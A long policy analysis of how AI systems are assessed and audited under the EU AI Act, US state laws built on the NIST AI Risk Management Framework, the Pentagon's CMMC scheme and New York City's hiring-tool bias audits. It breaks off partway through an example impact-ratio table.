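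Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the same principles should apply to the drafting, and wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the bodies produced them. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission called this quotation incomplete and accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final drafts. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they can comment but cannot draft or vote.

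The Commission reads the 2024 judgment on access to documents narrowly. A draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, so in the Commission's view the public interest recognised by the court does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that it must refuse access to these papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The first argument is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but the second goes further than the judges did. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

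Critics gain the right to read a standard for free only after the Commission has approved it. They can still lobby the European Parliament or a member state, either of which can formally object to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also suggested ways to be more transparent, which the Commission is free to decline. The status of the minutes is still unsettled. EN 18286 would make a good test case because it is now part of EU law, so anyone refused its drafting records could ask a court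 whether those should stay confidential too.

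## Who assesses high-risk AI systems under the AI Act

The delay in the standards matters more because most providers of high-risk AI systems will carry out their own conformity assessments. Article 43 of the AI Act requires an outside assessor for only a few kinds of system.

### Finding the route

A provider of a high-risk system can work out its route by answering these questions in order:

1. Is the system a product, or a safety component of one, in a category that needs outside assessment under an EU product law listed in the Act, such as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR)? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment.
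2. If not, does the system use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions? If so, a notified body assesses it under Annex VII. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose to assess the system itself instead.
3. If neither applies, the provider assesses the system itself under Annex VI. This covers the Act's other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and most police software.

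A system can meet the first test and also appear on the list of sensitive uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that lawmakers have decided that such systems should follow the product route.

| | Hiring software | Face recognition in a stadium | Melanoma detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Annex VI | Annex VII, at least until standards exist | MDR procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements |
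| Assessor before sale | The provider | A notified body | A notified body for medical devices |
| Outside access to data | None before sale | Full access where relevant and necessary | The same |
| Outside access to the model | None before sale | Last resort | The same |
| Longest certificate | No certificate | Four years | Five years |

### The provider's own check

Under Annex VI, the company that decided its hiring software must forward at least 85% of qualified applicants does its own assessment. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the software meeting the Act's requirements, and that its design process and planned monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and registers the software in an EU database, together with the declaration and the instructions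 for use.

No one outside the company has to question its reasons for choosing 85% before the software goes on sale. By signing the declaration, the company takes legal responsibility for the software. The national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, can later demand the documentation and datasets. However, it needs a reason to investigate, and rejected applicants will rarely have the evidence to provide one.

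A company can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must write down its reasoning and register the system, and an authority may ask to see the assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so it is unavailable to most software that ranks job applicants.

Lawmakers relied on self-assessment because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety. The preamble to the 2024 Act gives this reason for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can extend outside assessment under Annex VII to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep hiring software under self-assessment even if self-assessment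 worked badly.

### What a notified body may examine

Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned fans in stadium camera footage. It applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another. The notified body assesses the company's quality management system against Article 17 and examines the software's technical documentation.

Where relevant and necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if need be. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's tests do not satisfy it. This goes further than an FDA review, which is mostly indirect verification.

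The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient. An assessor can still test face recognition software without seeing its parameters, by running it on photographs the assessor chooses and counting the errors for men and women, or for people with lighter and darker skin.

If an AI system fails the assessment because of its training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the model before applying again. Notified bodies also tell one another about certificates they have refused, so a company cannot hide a refusal by applying to another body.

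The stadium company must use a notified body as long as no harmonised standards cover the Act's requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 does not change this, because it covers the quality management system. If the Official Journal later cites standards for all those requirements, including risk management and accuracy, a company that applies them in full can choose to assess itself under Annex VI.

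Self-assessment is presumably allowed because a precise standard leaves less for an assessor to judge. But the draft risk-management standard lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a provider could choose its own limit and then judge whether it had met that limit. The case for self-assessment would be much stronger if the standards set limits that a provider could fail to meet.

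If a company selling to the police, to immigration or asylum authorities, or to EU institutions takes the Annex VII route, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and the company cannot choose its assessor. This removes the commercial relationship between assessor and client, but the authority needs staff who can test face-recognition software.

### Medical devices under two laws

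A notified body already assesses the melanoma detector under the MDR, and from August 2028 that assessment will include the AI Act's requirements. Lawmakers also applied Annex VII's rules on access to data and models to device assessments. In 2026 they added the annex's rules on assessing and monitoring the quality system, so the assessor must now check compliance with Article 17 too.

MDCG 2025-6, guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board published in June 2025, explains how the two laws fit together. It takes the form of questions and answers, and is not binding. Its main points are these:

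- A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under the AI Act only if the MDR, or its sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics, requires a notified body to assess it. Most class I software is therefore outside the high-risk rules, while software in class IIa or above is inside them.
- High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR.
- Manufacturers can put the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality system and technical documentation instead of building a second set.

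The MDR allows a hospital, under certain conditions, to build software for its own patients without a notified body. By the same logic, the high-risk rules for products would not apply to such a hospital.

The last point on the list saves a good deal of paperwork, but the two laws do not cover quite the same risks. Under the MDR, a melanoma detector that misses cancers on dark skin is a safety hazard. Under the AI Act, it may also interfere with the right to non-discrimination, which an assessor trained in device safety may have little experience judging. MDCG 2025-6 tells manufacturers to consider both risks but gives assessors no threshold for either.

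The guidance also predates the 2026 amendments, so its dates are outdated, and more changes are likely. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 it also proposed that the AI Act no longer apply directly to medical devices, a change lawmakers have since made for machinery.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

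For machinery, the European Union now requires the Commission to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and most of the Act no longer applies directly. Lawmakers also confirmed that manufacturers need not choose outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI. Where a product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, it can still do so, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. This option is of little use until those standards or specifications exist.

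The amendments also made it easier for notified bodies to start work. An organisation seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can make one application and go through one assessment, provided the product law has such a procedure. BSI (2026) welcomed the idea in its recommendations on the amendments but drew attention to that condition. The designation will use a new list of codes to specify which products and AI technologies a body may assess. A body competent in imaging devices, for instance, would not automatically be entitled to assess emotion recognition.

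Existing notified bodies under product laws may assess AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act. Authorities must already have checked these bodies' independence and expertise, and the bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk duties for medical devices begin. The article sets only the application deadline. If the preamble is right, a manufacturer that leaves its assessment until spring 2028 will need a body that is already designated.

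The Commission's AI Office is now generally responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires before sale when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office entrusts the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf, but the provider still pays them directly.

### Too few assessors

Under the Act, a member state needs a notifying authority before it can designate organisations as notified bodies. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name this authority and a market surveillance authority. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

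Some countries have since acted. In July 2026 Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law, which gives the Federal Network Agency both roles. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026), a statement from the association of German testing companies, welcomed the law and called for the designation process to be set up quickly.

By the end of March 2026, the Dutch accreditation council had accredited two testing companies to assess biometric AI. DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, and BSI (2026) followed with a temporary accreditation. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* overstates DEKRA's position by calling it the first "officially authorized" organisation. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a notifying authority must still designate the company, and the Commission and other member states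 then have two weeks to object. In June the Netherlands had only a draft law naming its notifying authorities, so neither accreditation could yet lead to a Dutch designation.

Notified bodies for medical devices have warned about limited capacity for some time. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) welcomed a coordinated approach to designation because the timetable was so tight. Six months later, Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported the association's warning that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB's members had faced a similar shortage under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Only about 20 bodies were designated when the MDR began to apply in May 2021, and in 2023 lawmakers gave makers of older devices several more years to comply, partly because notified bodies lacked capacity.

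According to IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, when the Commission called for evidence before proposing the 2026 amendments, the medical-device bodies asked that authorities rely on existing designations to avoid repeating assessments. They also wanted notified bodies to remain economically sustainable, possibly with reimbursement. The interim power partly meets the first request.

The second may be harder to meet, particularly for biometric systems. A testing company has to hire AI specialists and pay for accreditation to serve a market that covers only one of the Act's listed areas. Some of its clients could switch to self-assessment as soon as the standards are available. The delay of the high-risk rules gives everyone more time but postpones the income from the first certificates.

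### What the breast-implant scandal showed

Even if there were enough notified bodies, outsiders would need a reason to trust their certificates. The best-known reason for doubt is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which used industrial silicone in breast implants that a notified body had certified.

The German body TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and examined the implants' design on paper. The file described an approved medical gel. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited the company eight times, always with notice. They never inspected business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

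Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying the approved silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that notified bodies then had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court said the system exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine when a careless notified body must pay them.

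National courts reached opposite results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered it to pay about 20,000 women provisional compensation of €3,000 each. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

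In 2013 the Commission tightened the rules for designating notified bodies and recommended unannounced audits, which the MDR later made compulsory. During these audits, the notified body must normally test a sample of devices, or a sample from the production process, against the technical documentation. Experts from the Commission and other member states also help assess any organisation that applies for designation.

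A company could send its notified body a carefully tested AI model and sell customers a cheaper one, or release an update that nobody outside the company has examined. An assessor could catch this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the assessed and sold files (short fingerprints that change if a file is altered), or by testing a copy obtained from a customer. Annex VII allows additional tests during periodic audits but does not require them.

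The AI Act does not require unannounced audits either. The melanoma company must expect them because the MDR applies to it, but no such rule covers the stadium company. Nor does the Act require foreign experts to help assess bodies applying for designation. Although lawmakers wrote the Act after the PIP scandal, its rules for face recognition are weaker in both respects than the MDR's rules for medical devices.

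### When the assessed company pays

The company under assessment usually chooses its notified body and pays the fee. A body known for refusing certificates may lose clients, so it has a financial reason to be lenient even if all its auditors are honest.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment, and Gujarat's auditors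 were supervised much more loosely than European notified bodies. It does show that auditors chosen and paid by the factories misreported on a large scale, and that a different arrangement greatly reduced the misreporting.

Defenders of the European system reply that a notified body has a great deal to lose. Under the AI Act it must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, it may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its assessments, and it must normally carry liability insurance. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation and order it to cancel certificates it should not have issued. The Commission can investigate a body's competence and, if the member state fails to act, withdraw the designation itself. Since the French judgments, a notified body also risks having to pay victims.

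These safeguards probably deter gross negligence. They are less likely to correct a habit of giving clients the benefit of the doubt, because a supervisor reviewing a file will struggle to prove that an assessor should have rejected a 4% share of dark-skinned patients when no rule sets a minimum. Clearer criteria would help here as much as stricter supervision.

The Commission could have tested a different arrangement through the AI Office, which gives notified bodies work on the systems it supervises. The Commission would have assigned these bodies itself and paid them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Lawmakers adopted half of this arrangement, and the notified body will act for the Commission but bill the provider.

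## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in state law and federal contracts

EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act's duties first and then asked standards bodies to supply the details. Some American states have instead given legal effects to an existing voluntary text, usually the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST is a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate AI companies.

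NIST released version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, after Congress called for it in a 2020 law. The framework is meant to be voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so that a bank, a hospital and a software start-up can all apply it. That breadth makes it popular with legislators but hard to use as a legal test.

### What the framework specifies

NIST organises the framework around four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and makes people responsible for risks. Under Map, it works out what an AI system is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each worded as a result to achieve.

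The outcome in Measure 2.11 is that the fairness and bias issues found under Map "are evaluated and results are documented". A company whose hiring software forwards 85% of qualified applicants under 50 but only 80% of those over 50 could compare men with women, ignore age and file a one-page memo, and it would have evaluated bias and documented the result. Proper mapping might have identified age as a concern, but the company did the mapping too.

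Even if the company found the five-point gap, it would satisfy Measure 2.11 by recording the figure. The company decides what to do about the gap under the Manage function, using its own risk tolerance because NIST does not prescribe one. Measure 2.11 therefore has no pass mark. It also has no list of required documents and names nobody outside the company who may inspect them.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, is more specific than the framework itself. It covers twelve risks that generative models create or make worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory of the framework. The actions for Measure 2.11 include running bias benchmarks and comparing a system's performance across demographic groups. An auditor could check whether a company had run a particular benchmark, but NIST does not say what score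 is good enough, and organisations choose the actions that suit their own goals.

According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is revising the framework, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One category under Govern deals with workforce diversity, so the revision will probably affect at least that category.

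### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* recounts how lawmakers cut it back from a much broader bill on high-risk AI. The Act mainly prohibits using AI for bad purposes. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

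The Act refers to NIST's guidance only in a defence and does not require any company to follow it. Commentators have overstated the protection this defence gives. Fryc treats it as a defence for companies that comply with the AI RMF or a similar framework, and Baker Botts, a law firm, lists substantial compliance with the framework as a protection on its own.

The wording in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is narrower. A defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a defendant relying on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the text the same way.

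This defence therefore does not protect a company that never found the violation, however good its compliance record. A company that found the violation through testing does not need to have followed a framework to use the defence. Most reviews of hiring software will involve some testing, so many defendants could leave NIST out of their case.

The defence also fits awkwardly with a ban on intentional discrimination, because a company cannot easily discover its own intentions. It makes more sense when an employee has acted without the company's knowledge. For example, a product manager might tell an engineer to mark down everyone who graduated before 1995, to exclude older applicants, and the company's annual review might then find the rule in the code.

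If the case reached court, the Texas attorney general would have to prove the violation. The Act does not assign the burden of proving the defence, but defendants in Texas ordinarily have to plead and prove an affirmative defence, so the company would probably have to prove it. The company would need a dated report showing how the review found the rule, and evidence of substantial compliance. The obvious evidence of compliance is a table of the profile's suggested actions, with the company's records for each one or its reason for omitting it. Many actions would not apply, because NIST wrote them for software that generates text or images and this product ranks CVs.

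The Act does not define "substantially". In court, the company's expert could testify that the company had carried out three quarters of the relevant actions, and the state's expert could answer that it had skipped the ones on bias. NIST does not certify companies against its guidance, so the judge would have no official assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give the judge an outside assessment, though mainly of how the company manages AI. No published court decision seems to have interpreted the phrase yet.

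Most cases will probably end before a lawsuit. The attorney general must give a company written notice and 60 days to fix a violation, and cannot sue if the company fixes it, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The defence is most useful to a company with an uncurable violation, because the company cannot use the 60 days to fix it.

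The attorney general's access to evidence is also limited. After receiving a complaint through its website, the office can demand a high-level description of the system, its training data and its safeguards, along with "any metrics the person uses" to evaluate performance. A company that doesn't measure performance therefore has no metrics to provide. The office can ask for other documents it reasonably needs, but the Act does not require companies to create them.

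### Colorado's duty, before and after

The Colorado General Assembly went much further in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). A company that used high-risk AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would also have needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, as well as the company's size, the systems it used and the data they processed.

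This was close to a complete auditable duty. The company had to produce a written policy and an impact assessment, repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. The attorney general could demand these documents. A company that had met its obligations would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

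The criterion was still weak because a programme can be reasonable considering the AI RMF without adopting much of it. The company could argue that it had read Measure 2.11 and sensibly decided on a lighter check. However, the attorney general could make rules on what a programme had to contain and designate other frameworks, and could have used those powers to supply the tests that NIST had left out.

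The 2024 act also had a defence, which was stricter than the Texas one. The company had to find the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cure it, and be "otherwise in compliance with" a framework. The act explicitly put the burden of proving all this on the company. The duty treated NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as alternatives, but the defence joined them with "and". Read literally, a company choosing that option had to comply with both.

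Nobody has had to prove such compliance, because the Colorado act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations. After a special session in August 2025 failed to produce a rewrite, lawmakers moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates and public bodies to draft a replacement.

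The AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 the court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court acted because lawmakers were likely to replace the act, and did not rule on the merits. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the act, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

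Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The enacted text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001, although commentators have differed on whether the reference to NIST survived. It also requires no risk management programme and offers no defence for following a framework.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of companies using the technology | Prevent algorithmic discrimination through reasonable care | Tell people about automated decisions and let them respond |
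| Criterion | A programme that is reasonable in light of NIST's framework or another | Notice before use, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Evidence | Policy, impact assessments and related records | Records that demonstrate compliance, kept for three years |
| Assessor | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Time to fix a violation | None guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |
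| Defence for following a framework | Yes | No |

The 2026 act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies have to disclose and how people can ask for a human to reconsider a decision.

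The narrower act is easier to enforce in one respect. An investigator can compare the date of a rejection with the date of the letter explaining it, whereas investigators could disagree about whether a programme was reasonable. But a company can explain a rejection promptly and clearly even if its software is unfair. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still cover that unfairness. The new act divides fault between the software's developer and the company using it, and voids contracts that shift such liability from one to the other. However, a rejected applicant would again have to find enough evidence to bring a case.

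### Other safe harbours

Other states have borrowed parts of these models. Arnold & Porter reports that Utah added a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised frameworks, and that Connecticut lets courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment cases. Fryc describes a Montana law that requires a risk management framework for AI in critical infrastructure, and a New York bill under which the attorney general would name the acceptable frameworks.

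Bills proposed in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would require more in return for protection. Developers would be protected from product-liability suits if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice. They would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet covering training data, foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. The phrase "best practice" is as vague as anything in the Texas Act, but a public official would receive the evidence before anyone was harmed.

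Following a framework can also help a company that no statute protects. Fryc notes that courts have often looked favourably on compliance with industry standards when deciding punitive damages. The exceptions include a company that followed the standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it. A company that documents its five-point age gap under Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF and then does nothing has therefore created evidence that it knew of the risk.

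### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. The president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the administration has turned to courts and agencies. The Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case was one result. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to add similar language to that year's defence bill also failed.

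The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made another argument in a proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, which Arnold & Porter summarises. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission argued that Colorado's liability rules pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, perhaps in ways that Section 5 forbids, and that federal law may therefore override those rules. It acknowledged that Colorado had narrowed its law, but said the 2026 act raised many of the same concerns.

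This argument was easier to make against the 2024 act, which created a new duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The 2026 act mostly confirms that existing discrimination law applies when software influences a decision. If that puts illegal pressure on developers, the ordinary law on biased hiring tests might too. A policy statement does not bind courts, which would have to decide whether federal law overrides the state's. Still, the threat affects companies that must decide now what to build, and Arnold & Porter advises them to prepare for the Colorado rules while watching the FTC. The Texas ban is less exposed to this argument because it covers only intentional discrimination.

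The federal government can also affect state law without overriding it. The Texas defence refers to "the most recent version" of NIST's profile, and the 2024 Colorado act referred to the latest version of the AI RMF. If NIST removed its suggestions on testing for bias, a Texas company could substantially comply without any such tests, and the rule would have changed without a vote by the Texas legislature. Following the latest version keeps a law up to date but gives control of the criterion to an agency that takes instructions from the White House.

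The Texas Act names the profile by its full title, which could change. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but left legal definitions alone for now. A court would presumably accept a renamed version of the profile, but the company would have one more point to argue.

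### A NIST text that became auditable

NIST has written other voluntary guidance that did become a duty that can be checked. Its Special Publication 800-171, first published in 2015, covers protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, on contractors' computers. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 security requirements. Defence contracts made them binding and required contractors to implement them fully by 31 December 2017.

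In 2018 NIST published a companion, SP 800-171A, that breaks the 110 requirements into 320 statements that an assessor can find to be true or false. For example, one requirement is to use multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for certain accounts. The companion turns it into four statements:

- The company has identified its privileged accounts, such as those of system administrators.
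- It uses multifactor authentication when someone logs in to a privileged account on the machine itself.
- It does so when someone logs in to a privileged account over a network.
- It does so when someone logs in to an ordinary account over a network.

For each requirement, the companion also suggests which documents to examine, which staff to interview and which mechanisms to test. An assessor can watch an ordinary employee log in and see whether the system prompts for a second factor.

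Clearly stated requirements did not ensure compliance while companies assessed themselves. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements. From late 2020 companies had to give the Pentagon a score. It started at 110 and fell by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, to a minimum of −203. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, but it corrected the figure only nearly a year later, after the government had served a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

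The Pentagon's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2020, simplified in 2021 and put into binding rules that took effect in December 2024. It has three levels:

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
| 2 | The 110 in SP 800-171 | An outside assessor every three years, or the company itself for some contracts |
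| 3 | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

A company needs a score of at least 88 to get a conditional Level 2 certificate. It must then meet the remaining requirements within 180 days, and it can postpone almost none worth more than one point. A company that uses multifactor authentication for administrators and remote workers but not for ordinary office staff loses three points. If it meets every other requirement, it scores 107 but still fails, because it cannot postpone the missing one. Without the certificate, it cannot win a contract that requires one. A senior official must also affirm compliance every year, which exposes the company to fraud claims if the statement is false.

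The Pentagon is introducing the scheme in four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the Pentagon's schedule, the second began on 10 November 2026 and made outside certification the normal condition for Level 2 contracts. Level 3 requirements follow a year later, and the rules cover all relevant contracts from 10 November 2028.

CMMC has some of the weaknesses of Europe's notified bodies. The company chooses and pays its assessor, although the assessor may not also act as its consultant. There are also too few assessors. The Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need outside certification at Level 2, but fewer than 100 assessment firms were authorised when the first phase began. Even 100 firms would each have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. The Pentagon estimates that certification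 costs a small company more than $100,000 over three years.

The Pentagon also handles new versions differently from Texas. NIST reorganised SP 800-171 into 97 requirements in May 2024, but the Pentagon kept its contractors on the older version. Companies and assessors therefore know exactly which text applies, although NIST has replaced it.

### Extending the model to AI security

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is meant to extend this approach to AI. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI and machine-learning systems it acquires. The framework must address risks such as stolen models, poisoned training data and insider threats. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build it on existing schemes, including CMMC, and to write it into procurement rules. The Pentagon was due to give Congress a progress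 report by mid-June 2026, but the act sets no date by which contractors must comply.

NIST is preparing material that could fit such a scheme. It is working on a cybersecurity profile for AI and, according to its notice on the profile, "control overlays" for securing AI systems. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, to a particular technology. SP 800-171 came from the same catalogue, so AI security requirements could develop in a similar way. They would cover whether an outsider could steal or tamper with the hiring software, while other laws would govern how it treats older applicants.

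### What the AI framework lacks

The 320 statements were NIST's own contribution to making SP 800-171 auditable. The Pentagon supplied the pass mark, the assessors and the consequences. NIST could therefore write a similar companion to the AI RMF without becoming a regulator. For hiring software, Measure 2.11 might become four statements:

- The company has listed the groups that the software could treat unfairly, including every group that discrimination law protects.
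- It has measured the selection rate for each group, with confidence intervals.
- It set a limit for the gap between groups before it saw the results.
- It recorded what it did whenever a gap exceeded the limit.

The company that ignored age would fail the first statement. None of the four statements sets the limit, so a company could still choose a generous one. SP 800-171 sometimes allows this too. For its requirement to limit failed login attempts, the companion requires only that the company has defined a means of doing so and put it into practice. A regulator or a large buyer could add the number later, as the Pentagon did with its score of 88.

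NIST has good reasons to hesitate. SP 800-171 protects one kind of information for one main customer, and a login screen works much the same way in every company. The AI RMF has to cover chatbots, credit scoring and factory robots, which differ in the harms and groups that matter. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for evaluating AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations would use it to design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

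NIST depends on companies to volunteer their time and experience, and they may be less frank if they expect their suggestions to become grounds for a penalty. The current revision also shows how political the subject has become. A checkable statement about bias would be easier to attack than a loosely worded outcome, because opponents could point to exactly what it required.

These reasons are weaker for a companion limited to one use, such as hiring, where discrimination law already defines which groups matter and employers already record whom they reject. They are weaker still now that legislators have started to attach penalties and defences to the framework. If NIST does not write the statements, a Texas judge may have to decide what "substantially complies" means with help only from the parties' experts.

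## Rules that fix the calculation: New York City's bias audits and China's generative-AI tests

NIST lets companies decide how to measure bias, but New York City prescribes the calculation. Its Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly audit of certain hiring and promotion software. China has gone further for chatbots and other generative AI, setting minimum sample sizes and pass rates for testing them.

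### The impact ratio

A New York employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of each group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool screens 2,000 applicants:

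| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 320 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black | 400 | 128 | 32% | 0.80 |
| Hispanic | 270 | 81 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Native American | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.75 |

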